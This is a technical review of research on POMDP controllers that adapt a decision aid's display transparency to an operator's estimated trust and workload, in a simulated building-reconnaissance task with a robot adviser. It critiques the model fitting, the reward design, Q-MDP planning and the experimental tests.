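| High workload | Medium transparency was more likely than low to reduce workload, and high transparency was the least likely | None reported |

Akash and colleagues suggest that low transparency can confuse operators and make decisions take more time and effort. If so, a moderately detailed display can reduce a slow operator's workload more than a recommendation alone. This agrees with the Western Australian finding that operators who saw the aid's reasoning decided faster. For designers, this is the most useful pattern in the model because it shows that removing information is not always the right response to overload.

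The seven thermal images had the opposite effect, keeping people in the high-workload state, although some of this may be due to the time it takes to look at them.

Akash and colleagues interpret the loss of trust under high transparency as better calibration, because the images help participants avoid trusting a wrong recommendation. This is plausible, but the transition probabilities aren't enough to confirm it. A 30% chance of moving to low trust could mean that participants reject exactly the 30% of advice that is wrong, or that they reject 30% of all advice at random. To tell which, the researchers would need to compare how often participants rejected right and wrong advice.

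The robot's recommendation also had a large effect. When it recommended heavy armour, participants had a more than 91% chance of moving to high trust or staying there. They were less likely to have high trust, and more likely to have high workload, when it recommended light armour, which could lead to an injury.

### The earlier model from 79 participants

The Purdue group had already estimated a similar model using data from 79 people. Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, found that high transparency tended to raise low trust and reduce high trust, and was always likely to increase workload. In the later model, the effect of a display depends on the recommendation and the last experience as well as the operator's state.

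The experiments differed in too many ways for the comparison to show why the results were different. In the second part of *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (2019), Akash, Reid and Jain describe missions of 14 buildings and a robot that was right 80% of the time. They sorted response times into fast, medium and slow instead of fitting a curve. Their 79 participants made about 3,300 decisions, whereas the later model was estimated from 8,820 decisions made with a redesigned display.

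Mistakes also wasted much more time in the earlier task. Searching a building took 15 seconds with protective gear and 5 without it, but an unprotected participant who met danger lost another two minutes. When the robot reported no danger, following its advice took 29 seconds on average, compared with 15 for wearing the gear anyway. In the later task, following the advice took 9 seconds and wearing the gear took 7. Participants in the earlier experiment therefore had a much stronger reason to refuse advice to go unprotected, whatever they thought of the robot.

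The earlier finding on trust could also arise without any change in trust. Suppose participants with the most detailed display ignore their opinion of the robot, judge each building from the evidence, and so accept 70% of the robot's advice. The model would then show a 70% chance of moving from low to high trust and a 30% chance of moving from high to low. If people with sparser displays mostly repeat their previous choice, the detailed display will appear to raise low trust and lower high trust, when it has made trust less relevant to the decision.

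### When "trust" is another name for compliance

In the later model, one acceptance multiplies the odds of high trust by about 337 (97.87% divided by 0.29%), and one rejection multiplies the odds of low trust by about 47. The chance of moving from high to low trust is therefore close to the share of people who reject a recommendation after accepting the previous one, which a researcher could calculate by counting, without a hidden state.

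This is a particular problem for participants who wear heavy armour in every building, because the model can only describe their choices as trust that rises and falls with the robot's report. Such participants could partly explain the high probability of "high trust" after the robot recommends heavy armour.

In the delivery-robot model, a person's choice depends on the difficulty of the delivery as well as on trust. A reconnaissance model could remedy the problem in a similar way, by making the chance of agreement depend on both trust and the recommendation. This would take four emission probabilities instead of two, and the model could then represent a cautious person with steady trust who accepts heavy armour but refuses light armour.

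Researchers can also compare the hidden state with what people report, though this hasn't been done for the reconnaissance model. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants supervised a robot that collected objects from shelves, and rated their trust from time to time on an 11-point scale. The model's median probability of high trust rose with the ratings. This is some evidence that its hidden state represents trust, but it doesn't show that the model can follow one person's changes in trust.

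Ratings can also help estimate a model. Williams, Yuh and Jain, in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, used them along with behaviour in a POMDP based on 340 participants. A few ratings during the training experiment would be worth collecting for a better estimate of trust, and operators would not have to give them once the controller was in use.

### Differences between people

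A model fitted to pooled data from many operators may not describe any one of them. Suppose half of the operators each have a 10% chance of losing trust after a mistake and the other half each have a 50% chance. The pooled estimate is 30%, so a controller that uses it would intervene too often with some people and too rarely with others.

The same research group found evidence of this. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) divides participants in a reconnaissance task into "Followers", who readily trust automation, and "Preservers", who don't. A separate model for each group represented the participants better than a single model did, and the resulting control policies suggested that a single policy for everyone would calibrate trust less well.

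Other researchers have found different groups. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes work by Guo and Yang that identified people who update their trust roughly as probability theory recommends, people whose trust swings widely and people who hardly trust the automation. The number and nature of the groups probably depend on the task and the sorting method, so a designer should not assume that Followers and Preservers will appear elsewhere.

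Fitting a model to each group of similar people is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. The Purdue trust model has 27 free parameters, and each participant made only 45 decisions, too few to fit a personal model. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), group models predicted trust better than a general model. The controller still has to assign each new operator to a group, and it may choose the wrong one in the first few trials, when it has little data on their behaviour.

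### Data from displays that never change

Each participant in the training experiment used one display for a whole mission. The estimated effect of low transparency therefore comes from people who had seen no other display since the mission began. An adaptive controller, however, might show the thermal images on one trial and remove them on the next. The operator might then miss the images, wonder why they had gone or need a moment to adjust. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out these effects and that the effects may matter.

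The remedy is to collect some data with a display that changes at random from trial to trial. The designer could then add a variable for whether the display has just changed, which would double the number of actions to 24 and the number of free transition probabilities to 96. Recording which display came before would take 36 actions and 144 probabilities, the same number that the independence assumption was meant to avoid.

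Data from a working controller can mislead when used in place of experimental data. If the controller shows more detail to people who are struggling, detailed displays will tend to coincide with poor decisions even if the detail helps. The model corrects for this only as far as it estimates the operator's state accurately. Choosing the display at random on a small share of trials would give a fairer comparison.

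### Checking the model before using it

The most important check is whether the model predicts the behavior of people whose data weren't used to fit it. Akash and colleagues fitted their models to all 588 missions. They then tested the finished controller on new participants, but didn't test the models' predictions. A controller's success or failure doesn't show which part of the model was right.

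To test the model's predictions, a designer could divide the 196 participants into five groups of about 39, fit the model to four groups and predict each choice in the fifth from the choices before it, then repeat this until every group has been predicted. The split should be by person, because one person's decisions resemble one another and having some in both the fitting and test data would make the test too easy. The designer can score the predictions by averaging −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69, and giving 80% to every actual choice scores 0.22.

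The score is hard to interpret without a simpler model for comparison. One option is a table of how often people accept advice under each action after accepting or rejecting the last recommendation. It contains 24 numbers, as many as the trust model's transition tables. If the POMDP doesn't predict compliance better than this table, its hidden state adds nothing to the prediction. Another option is a model in which a person weighs the time each choice is likely to take. Li, Lu and Yin, in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that earlier researchers often modelled reliance as this sort of cost-benefit analysis, and propose a Markov model as an alternative. The equivalent test for the workload model is the probability density it assigns to new participants' response times.

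Both estimation methods can stop at a poor answer, so the designer should run each many times from different random starting values. Several runs should reach the same best likelihood with nearly the same probabilities. If runs with almost equal likelihoods give different answers about whether the images raise or lower trust, the designer can't tell from the data which is true. The two states may come out in the opposite order in different runs, so the designer has to match them by their rates of agreement before comparing the runs.

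A further check is to simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the estimation method recovers the values that produced them. Each simulated dataset should be the same size as the real experiment, 588 missions of 15 trials each. If the true chance of losing trust under some action is 30%, for example, but estimates from 100 simulated experiments range from 10% to 60%, the real experiment was too small to estimate that chance usefully.

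The designer should also simulate people who don't fit the model, such as participants who always prefer heavy armour, and estimate the POMDP from their choices. If the resulting model resembles the one estimated from real participants, the pattern in the real data is weak evidence of changing trust. Simulated people are only as realistic as their rules, though. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) compared a simulation with a meta-analysis of real experiments, and the strength of the simulated effects fell within the published range for only four of eight categories.

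Every transition probability needs an uncertainty interval. One method, the bootstrap, draws 196 participants at random from the original 196, allowing repeats, and refits the model. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates of each probability gives an approximate interval. Drawing whole participants, with all three of their missions, accounts for the similarity among one person's decisions.

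The designer can also use these repeated fits to see how much the uncertainty matters in practice, by working out the best display for a given situation under each fitted model. If medium transparency is best in nearly all of them, the choice is safe to build into a controller. If low transparency is best in half of them and medium in the other half, the experiment has not shown which display to use, and the designer should collect more data on that situation or leave the display unchanged there.

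## Designing a controller that varies the display

A model of trust and workload predicts how an operator is likely to react to each display. To choose between displays, a controller also needs a measure of which reaction is best. A designer can build such a controller in four steps:

1. State the objective, such as finishing a mission as quickly as possible.
2. Turn the objective into a reward, a number that scores every outcome the model can predict.
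3. Give the controller a formula for updating its belief (its current probabilities for the operator's trust and workload) after each response.
4. Give it a policy, which is a rule that picks a display for every belief it might reach.

The designer sets the objective and the reward before anyone uses the aid. On each trial, the controller picks a display, records the operator's choice and response time, and updates its estimate of the operator's state.

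### Rewarding trust or rewarding good decisions

Akash and colleagues tried an objective of high trust and low workload in their first controller, which they presented in 2018 and published in 2019. They compared this objective with one that included good decisions, using the earlier reconnaissance task, in which the robot was right 80% of the time.

Under the trust-and-workload reward, the controller lost one point when the participant had low trust and one point when the participant had high workload, whether or not the participant chose correctly. The decision reward kept these penalties and also deducted 25 points when a participant wore the gear needlessly and 250 when a participant faced danger without it. This 10-to-1 ratio is close to that of the time wasted, which was 110 seconds for facing danger unprotected and 10 seconds for wearing the gear needlessly.

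The penalties for bad decisions are so large that the original penalties hardly matter. When the robot reports no danger, it has a 20% chance of being wrong, so accepting its advice loses 0.2 × 250 = 50 points on average and rejecting it loses 0.8 × 25 = 20. When the robot reports danger, accepting loses 5 points on average and rejecting loses 200. The decision reward therefore favours distrust when the robot reports no danger and trust when it reports danger.

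The two rewards led to very different policies:

| Robot's report | Policy from the trust-and-workload reward | Policy from the decision reward |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | High transparency when trust is probably low, except at high workload after a correct recommendation | More transparency when trust is probably high |
| Danger | Low transparency | Lower levels of transparency |

After a report of no danger, the policy rewarded for trust gives the detailed display to people who doubt the robot, while the policy rewarded for good decisions gives it to people who trust the robot. Both policies rely on a model in which Akash and colleagues found that high transparency tended to raise low trust and reduce high trust. The first policy therefore uses the detailed display to increase trust, and the second uses it to make trusting people more doubtful. When the researchers tested both policies,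 the decision reward led to fewer injuries, and they concluded that designers should aim for good performance rather than more trust.

### Other ways to state the objective

A designer could instead reward calibrated trust directly. Akash and colleagues studied partly automated driving with a controller that could turn on coloured boxes around cars and pedestrians in the driver's view. The controller gained a point when the driver had high trust in a reliable car or low trust in an unreliable one, lost a point for each mismatch, and scored nothing when the car's reliability was medium.

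This reward did not include workload, but workload still affected the policy because, in the model, workload could influence later trust. For example, when the car was highly reliable and no pedestrians were present, the policy showed the boxes only if the driver's workload was low. The researchers estimated the model from only ten drivers and did not test the policy on people.

Rewarding calibrated trust has a drawback when some mistakes are much worse than others. In the later reconnaissance task, the robot is right 70% of the time whether it recommends light or heavy armour, so an operator with calibrated trust would trust both recommendations equally, even though rejecting the light-armour advice saves time.

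The controller in *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) chooses whether to give advice or withhold it, and is rewarded only for correct decisions. The model accounts for advising too often through the person's hidden level of engagement, θ, not through a penalty in the reward. Engagement is the chance that the person follows advice when it appears. Advice the person did not need multiplies θ by 1 − η. Advice that prevents a mistake, or a mistake the person makes after ignoring advice, raises θ by η(1 − θ).

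With η = 0.3, two unnecessary pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.49, and a useful one then raises it to 0.64. A person who gets too much advice may ignore the next warning that matters. In one simulation of 100 decisions, the controller's users made 91% of decisions correctly, compared with 85% for users who always received advice and 77% for users who never did. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the corresponding figures were 87%, 84% and 65%. The users were simulated and the advice was always right, so these results do not show that real people would benefit.

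A designer could treat workload in the same way. Designers usually decide how many points to subtract from the reward when workload is high, which is largely guesswork. They could instead model the later effects of overload, such as tired operators no longer checking advice, and let the reward count only the resulting mistakes. The model would need data from sessions long enough for operators to tire, and a mission of 15 buildings may be too short.

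### A reward measured in seconds

For their 2020 controller, Akash and colleagues dropped the penalties for low trust and high workload and measured everything in time:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is minus the average time needed to search the building, and R_W is minus the average response time. The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much search time counts compared with response time. R_T depends on trust only because the model uses trust to predict whether the participant will accept the advice, so it does not reward trust itself, despite its subscript.

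To calculate R_T, the designer first works out how long each choice takes on average. As before, accepting light-armour advice takes 9 seconds and rejecting it takes 7. Accepting heavy-armour advice takes 7 seconds, and rejecting it takes 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds.

The next step is to weight these times by how often people at each level of trust accept advice. In the fitted model, people with high trust accept 97.87% of it and people with low trust accept 0.29%. After light-armour advice, for example, a person with high trust takes an average of 0.9787 × 9 + 0.0213 × 7 = 8.96 seconds.

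| Recommendation | Accept | Reject | Average with high trust | Average with low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds | 8.96 seconds | 7.01 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds | 7.21 seconds | 16.97 seconds |

The reward favours low trust by about 1.95 seconds when the robot recommends light armour, and high trust by about 9.76 seconds when it recommends heavy armour. High workload raises the mean response time from 0.70 to 2.97 seconds.

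Under this model, the best result a controller can achieve is low trust after every light-armour recommendation and high trust after every heavy-armour one, which averages 7.11 seconds per building. That saves about 1 second per building, or about 15 seconds per mission, compared with constant high trust. This result is almost the same as having the participant ignore the robot and wear heavy armour everywhere.

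These preferences depend on the robot's reliability. Following light-armour advice saves time only if the advice is right more than 80% of the time. With a robot that was right 90% of the time, following it would take 5 seconds, and the reward would favour high trust after both recommendations. If a designer improved the aid but kept the old reward, the controller would discourage people from taking good advice.

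### What the weight means

Akash and colleagues calculated policies for ζ = 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95. They describe 0.50 as giving decisions and response time equal importance. Because both parts of the reward are in seconds, a controller with ζ = 0.50 is designed to minimize the total time spent deciding and searching, which matches the instruction given to participants to search every building as fast as possible.

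At ζ = 0.91, a second of searching counts about 10 times as much as a second of deciding, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much. A designer who uses these weights needs a reason other than saving time, and the obvious one is that an injury is worse than a 20-second delay.

If that is the reason, it would be clearer to increase the injury penalty in R_T and leave ζ at 0.50. Raising ζ also gives more weight to the 4 seconds that a participant loses by wearing heavy armour in an empty building, which is unrelated to injury. Increasing the injury penalty from 20 seconds to about 81 would make blindly accepting light-armour advice as undesirable, relative to response time, as it is at ζ = 0.91. The designer would then have to justify one understandable number, the injury penalty.

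R_W also counts only the delay associated with high workload, not the effort, so an operator who thinks hard for two seconds gets the same score as one who glances away for two seconds. If effort matters for its own sake, or because it leads to fatigue, the designer has to add it to the reward separately.

### Updating the belief

After an operator responds, the controller calculates the new probability of each state s′ as:

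b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a)b(s) / P(o | b, a)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action and o is the observed response. This is the forward calculation used in estimating the trust model, divided by the overall probability of the response so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot recommends light armour and the controller estimates a 60% chance that the person's trust is high. With the chosen display, suppose 70% of people with high trust keep it and 30% of people with low trust gain it (both transition probabilities are invented). The predicted chance of high trust is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

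If the operator accepts, the new probability is:

0.54 × 0.9787 / (0.54 × 0.9787 + 0.46 × 0.0029) ≈ 99.7%

If the operator rejects the advice, the belief in high trust falls to about 2.4%. An acceptance would raise it to about 97%, even if the predicted chance had been only 10%.

Rejecting heavy-armour advice is a more ambiguous sign of trust because the model's predicted chance of high trust after that recommendation is above 91%. A rejection lowers a predicted chance of 91% to 18%, but lowers one of 99% only to 68%, because the model then treats the rejection as more likely to be a lapse by someone who trusts the robot.

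The controller's belief about workload changes more gradually because many response times fit both workload states. The model treats trust and workload as independent, so the controller can update its beliefs about them separately and multiply the probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains that if the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing the next action, so the controller doesn't need to store anything else. This may not hold if the model is wrong. The Purdue controller's belief, for instance, can't record that an operator has rejected only wrong advice.

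### Choosing a display with Q-MDP

The best policy would account for how each display affects the present decision, the operator's later states and the controller's later beliefs. Such a policy is difficult to calculate because a belief can take infinitely many values. Akash and colleagues use an approximation called Q-MDP, which assumes that the operator's state is uncertain now but will be fully visible from the next trial onwards.

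Under that assumption, the designer can ignore beliefs at first and calculate a value for each state and action:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′, a) + γV(s′)]

V(s′) is the total reward the controller can expect later if the operator is in state s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The researchers set it to 15/16 (0.9375) to suit a mission of 15 buildings, so a reward 15 trials away counts for about 38% of an immediate one. But a delay at the last building lengthens the mission as much as the same delay at the first, so it would be more accurate to weight every building equally and plan only for those that remain.

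The calculation also has to deal with the recommendation and the last experience, which the controller can't choose. In the earlier paper, Akash and colleagues compare these to disturbances in an ordinary control system, such as wind acting on an aircraft. To plan for future trials, they average over the possibilities:

Q^τ(s, τ) = Σ P(recommendation, experience) × Q(s, recommendation, experience, τ)

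V(s) = the largest value of Q^τ(s, τ) over the three displays τ

The robot recommends light armour half of the time and heavy armour the other half, and its previous recommendation was wrong 30% of the time. Light-armour advice therefore has a weight of 15% after a wrong recommendation and 35% after a right one. Heavy-armour advice has the same weights. The designer starts with rough values for V and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

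During a mission, the controller has the current recommendation and the last experience as inputs, so it does not need to average over them. For each display, it looks up Q for the four possible states of the operator, weights each value by the current probability of that state, and adds the results. It then shows the display with the highest total.

The formula for V mistakenly averages over recommendations before picking the best display, even though the controller can choose each future display after it receives the robot's recommendation. Suppose the low-transparency display is worth −9 with light-armour advice and −7 with heavy-armour advice, and the high-transparency display is worth −7 and −9 respectively. Either display is worth −8 on average, but a controller that waits for the recommendation can always get −7. The designer should find the best display for each combination of recommendation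 and experience, and then take the average. The mistake may not change many choices, because it undervalues every future state, but correcting it requires no extra data.

### Why high transparency appears only at higher weights

At ζ = 0.50, the policy never shows the thermal images:

| Recommendation | Last recommendation | Display at ζ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | Wrong | Medium if high trust and high workload are both likely, otherwise low |
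| Light armour | Right | The same, but the switch to medium comes at a lower probability of high trust |
| Heavy armour | Wrong | Medium, whether trust is likely to be high or low |
| Heavy armour | Right | Low if high trust and low workload are both likely, otherwise medium |

At ζ = 0.91 and 0.95, the policies use high transparency when the controller estimates a very high probability that the participant has high trust, and they use it more at 0.95.

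Comparing the gains and losses on a single trial explains most of this. After light-armour advice, the images are useful to the controller because they are the display most likely to move a participant from high to low trust. Let x be how much they reduce the chance of high trust compared with another display, and y how much they increase the chance of high workload. They are worth showing if:

ζ × 1.95x > (1 − ζ) × 2.27y

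| Weight ζ | Weighted gain from changing high trust to low | Weighted loss from changing low workload to high | Drop in the chance of high trust needed for each point of added high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.16 percentage points |
| 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.20 | 0.11 percentage points |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.11 | 0.06 percentage points |

Suppose the images reduce the chance of high trust by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of high workload by 20. They save an average of 0.20 seconds of searching and add 0.45 seconds of deciding. At ζ = 0.50 the two times count equally, so the images aren't worth showing. At ζ = 0.91 the weighted gain is 0.18 and the weighted loss is 0.04, so the images are worth showing. With these invented figures, the controller would begin to show the images at a ζ of about 0.70.

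A one-trial comparison leaves out effects on later trials, but for trust these are probably small. The robot recommends heavy armour half of the time, and after any such recommendation the participant has a more than 91% chance of high trust, whatever their previous state. A change in trust therefore rarely lasts long in the model.

The choice of display makes little difference when the robot recommends heavy armour. All three displays lead to high trust between 91% and 100% of the time, so changing the display can save at most 0.09 × 9.76 = 0.88 seconds of searching.

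The comparison also explains why the policies show the images only to people who probably trust the robot. Someone who distrusts it will reject light-armour advice and wear heavy armour, which the reward favours. In the model, extra information could only make that person more likely to choose light armour. At ζ = 0.50 the policy therefore generally uses low transparency, the display least likely to raise their trust, which gives only the robot's verdict and recommendation.

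One acceptance usually raises the belief in high trust to 97% or more, so the policies at the higher weights may often amount to a simple rule of showing the images when the operator accepted the last recommendation and the robot now advises light armour. If this rule nearly always gives the same result as the full policy, a designer could use it instead, since it is easier to explain and check.

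### What the model leaves out

The model behind Akash and colleagues' controller predicts the same chance that participants will accept the advice whether it is right or wrong. The controller therefore doesn't choose the images to help participants make a more informed decision, although the images may help real participants do so, as Akash and colleagues say.

The size of this omission is easy to calculate. Let H be the share of right light-armour advice that a participant accepts, and F the share of wrong light-armour advice. The average search time after such a recommendation is:

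7 − 2.8H + 4.8F seconds

Two participants could each accept 70% of light-armour advice but take different amounts of time. If one chooses at random, H and F are both 70% and the average is 8.4 seconds. If the other reads the images perfectly, accepting all of the right advice and none of the wrong, the average is 4.2 seconds. The model gives both participants 8.4 seconds. It would rate both as worse than a participant who rejected all the advice and took 7 seconds.

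Participants who sometimes misjudge the advice still save time overall by accepting light armour if H is more than about 1.7 times F. For example, someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice averages 5.7 seconds, 1.3 seconds less than if they always wore heavy armour. For that person, the images are worth showing at ζ = 0.50 if they add less than 1.3 seconds to the decision.

The model can be fixed by making acceptance also depend on the display and on whether the advice is right, as suggested earlier, and on the recommendation. Spaan notes that observations in a standard POMDP can already depend on the action as well as the state, so the display and recommendation are easy to include.

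This version has 24 acceptance probabilities instead of two. The original experiment contains about 440 wrong recommendations of each kind for each display, which should be enough for a first estimate. The designer might combine some probabilities if the data can't separate them.

The repair could reverse what the reward favours. Suppose, again with invented figures, that when the images are on screen, people with high trust accept 95% of correct advice to use light armour and 30% of such advice when it is wrong, while those with low trust accept 40% and 5%. The average search times are 5.78 seconds with high trust and 6.12 with low trust. The reward would then favour showing the images to people who distrust the robot, because the images could help them recognize when light armour is safe.

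The belief update would improve too, because by the next recommendation the search has shown whether the last advice was right. Suppose high and low trust were equally likely and the participant, looking at the images, rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. In the Purdue model, the chance of high trust falls to 2%. With the invented figures above, it falls only to 42%, because people who trust the robot would also reject most wrong advice when they can see the evidence.

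The search times also suggest showing the images only when the robot recommends light armour, which would require no estimate of trust. Compared with always wearing heavy armour, perfect use of the images saves 2.8 seconds when the robot recommends light armour and 1.2 seconds when it recommends heavy armour. If studying them adds about 2.27 seconds, as a move from low to high workload does in the model, showing them can save time only with light-armour advice, and only if participants read them well enough to get most of the 2.8-second saving.

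### Learning about the operator

Q-MDP has a different weakness, which would remain even if the model were perfect. It assumes that the operator's state will be visible after the next action, so it never chooses a display to learn about that state. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that this kind of policy can perform poorly when it is worth taking an action to gain information.

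The tiger problem illustrates the value of information. A person faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The person can listen for a small penalty, and will hear the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, when the person can be 97% sure where it is. Q-MDP assigns no value to the information gained by listening, because it assumes that the tiger's position will be known after the next action, whatever that action is.

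Spaan describes a problem in which this causes outright failure. The controller starts in one of two situations that look the same but call for different actions. Taking a harmless action twice returns the controller to its starting situation and reveals which one it is. Q-MDP assigns no benefit to taking these two actions.

This weakness probably does little harm with the original Purdue model. The controller receives the operator's choice and response time on every trial, whichever display it uses. The model links these to trust and workload in the same way for all three displays, so choosing a display for the information it will produce would gain little.

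Under the repaired model, some displays would reveal more about an operator's trust than others. Low trust is the likely reason when an operator rejects a bare recommendation, but an operator who rejects advice after studying the images may be responding to the images. Showing a bare recommendation early in a mission might therefore be worth a small delay, because the controller would learn more about the operator's trust. This would also apply if the model includes lasting differences between people, such as how readily they trust automation, because the controller could use what it learned early for the rest of the mission.

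A designer has several ways to include the value of information:

- **Solve the problem almost exactly.** Cassandra and colleagues solved a problem with 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations in under half an hour on the computers of the time. The Purdue model has four hidden states, or 16 if each is combined with the current recommendation and last experience. The designer would have to sort response times into a few categories, and the number of possible observations could still make the calculation slow.
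- **Use a grid of beliefs.** Because trust and workload are independent in the model, two probabilities describe the whole belief. Dividing each into 101 values gives 10,201 beliefs, or 40,804 when combined with the recommendation and last experience. A computer can calculate the best display at each of these points and estimate the values in between.
- **Use a point-based method.** Spaan describes programs such as PERSEUS and SARSOP, which plan only for a sample of beliefs that the controller is likely to reach. They suit larger models, including ones with more levels of trust or several types of operator.
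- **Search forward from the present belief.** Steyvers and Mayer do this by trying each action, simulating the possible responses, updating the belief after each one and repeating the process up to a set number of steps. With three displays, two choices and three categories of response time, looking three trials ahead in the reconnaissance task would mean checking about 93,000 sequences.

Akash and colleagues chose Q-MDP because exact methods become impractical as the numbers of actions and observations grow. That is a good reason in a large application, but the reconnaissance model is small enough for a designer to compare Q-MDP with a more accurate method and see whether the displays differ. The designer should repair the acceptance probabilities first, because with the original model even a perfect planner would still steer people towards heavy armour in every building.

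## Testing whether the controller helps

A controller that is optimal for its model can still fail to help, because real operators may not behave as the model predicts. The Purdue group tested its controllers on new participants once in 2018 and twice for the 2020 article. In each test, participants completed some missions with a controller choosing the display and others with a display that did not depend on their behaviour.

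### The 2018 test

Akash and colleagues recruited 81 people online for the earlier, 14-building version of the task. In the first mission, the baseline, the transparency level was chosen at random, and each of the three levels appeared about equally often. Two controllers then chose the level in the second and third missions, one controller per mission, in random order. One used the reward for high trust and low workload, and the other used the reward that also penalized bad decisions.

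The researchers compared the three missions on five measures:

| Measure | Overall test | People included | Comparisons between missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | F(2, 158) = 1.81, p = 0.17 | 80 | No significant difference |
| Average response time | F(2, 126) = 20.32, p < 0.0001 | 64 | Shorter than baseline with the decision reward (p = 0.0020), and shorter still with the trust-and-workload reward (p = 0.0008) |
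| Injuries | F(2, 134) = 15.76, p < 0.0001 | 68 | Fewer than baseline with the trust-and-workload reward (p = 0.0084), and fewer still with the decision reward (p = 0.0017) |
| Correct decisions | F(2, 156) = 0.32, p = 0.72 | 79 | No significant difference |
| Total mission time | F(2, 128) = 9.22, p = 0.0002 | 65 | Shorter than baseline with the trust-and-workload reward (p = 0.0438) and the decision reward (p = 0.0002) |

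F is the ratio of the variation between missions to the variation left after accounting for differences between people. The p-value is the chance of getting an F at least this large if the type of mission made no difference.

Both controllers reduced response times, injuries and total mission time relative to the baseline. The weakest result is the shorter mission time with the trust-and-workload reward. Its p-value of 0.0438 would not be significant after a common correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

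Injuries fell, but participants did not make significantly more correct decisions. A wrong decision in this task leads either to an injury or to needless use of protective gear, so if injuries fall while correct decisions stay level, needless use must rise. Participants therefore seem to have become more cautious without becoming much better at telling right advice from wrong. This evidence is indirect because the analyses of injuries and correct decisions excluded different participants.

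Greater caution was still useful, because the mission was 100 seconds shorter for each injury replaced by an unnecessary use of the gear. A participant would have to make every decision in the mission about 7 seconds faster to save as much time. Most of the improvement in mission time therefore probably came from fewer injuries.

The number of people included varies because the researchers removed outliers separately for each measure, using a standard rule that discards values far outside the middle half of the data. (The table's counts come from the second number in brackets after each F, which is twice the number of people, minus two.) For injuries, the outlier rule is likely to discard the people who were hurt most often, whom a controller most needs to help. An analysis that kept everyone would show whether the result depends on this choice.

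### The effect of practice

The baseline mission always came first, so participants had more practice at the task when they used either controller. They had learned where to look on the screen, which would make them faster. Many had also lost two minutes to an injury, which would make them more willing to wear the gear. Practice alone could therefore explain why the researchers found faster responses, fewer injuries and no change in the number of correct decisions.

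The size of the practice effect is unknown, but the group had data that could help estimate it. In the experiment behind the model, 79 people completed three missions of the same task without a controller. If they improved as much between their first mission and the later ones as the participants in the 2018 test did, the controllers probably added little. If they improved much less, that would suggest the controllers helped.

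The comparison between the two controllers doesn't have this problem, because their order was random. The decision reward led to fewer injuries and slower responses than the trust-and-workload reward. This is the test's most reliable finding, and it supports the researchers' advice to reward good performance instead of trust. The researchers did not report a significant difference in total mission time.

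Even this comparison doesn't show that adapting the display to the person helps. Akash and colleagues say that participants saw the more transparent displays more often under the decision reward. Seeing those displays more often might have prevented injuries and slowed responses, regardless of when they appeared.

The comparison with the baseline has the same weakness. In the group's earlier model, high transparency was always likely to raise workload. A controller that used high transparency on fewer than a third of trials might speed people up even if it chose those trials at random.

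### The 2020 tests

In later tests with the redesigned 15-building task, Akash and colleagues dealt with the practice problem by randomizing the order of all three missions.

| Test | People recruited | People kept | Displays each person used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 100 | Fixed high, controller with ζ = 0.50, controller with ζ = 0.95 |
| Second | 104 | 97 | Fixed medium, fixed high, controller with ζ = 0.91 |

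A higher ζ gives search time more weight relative to response time. The researchers scored each mission on both. The task assigned fixed times to each choice of armour, so search time measured how good the participant's decisions were. The researchers then combined the data from the two tests with data from the 196 people whose behaviour they had used to estimate the model. Those people had all used the three fixed displays.

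Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best decisions, followed by medium and then low. Participants responded faster with low and medium transparency than with high. The controlled displays fell between fixed low and fixed high on both measures, and came closer to fixed high as ζ increased. With ζ = 0.91, participants made better decisions than with fixed medium but took longer.

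The choice of display had a highly significant effect on search time (χ²(6) = 229.62) and response time (χ²(6) = 230.07). These tests detect only whether any display differed from any other. The large difference between the fixed low and fixed high displays could produce these results even if the controllers did not help, and the researchers report no separate tests of each controller against the fixed displays.

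Some comparisons are also between different people. Nobody used both a controlled display and fixed low, and nobody who used the controllers with ζ = 0.50 or 0.95 also used fixed medium. The researchers again excluded people with very slow responses, which removed 17% of participants in the first test and 7% in the second, so the two groups may have differed in how attentive they were. The statistical model allowed for differences between individuals, and all three experiments included fixed high as a common reference. But the most direct evidence is the comparison of ζ = 0.91 with fixed medium and fixed high, because the same 97 people used all three.

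### Mixtures of fixed displays

Akash and colleagues conclude that a designer can use ζ to trade better decisions against faster responses. The results support that conclusion, but a much simpler method would also work. Suppose a computer ignores the operator and picks the low or high display at random before each mission, with equal probability. Over many missions, average search time and average response time will both fall halfway between those of the two fixed displays. Raising the probability of the high display will bring the results closer to those of that display, as raising ζ does.

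Even if a controller's estimates of trust and workload are useless, its results should therefore fall between those of the two fixed displays. The policies also show the thermal images more often as ζ rises, which alone could explain why the results moved towards those of the high display.

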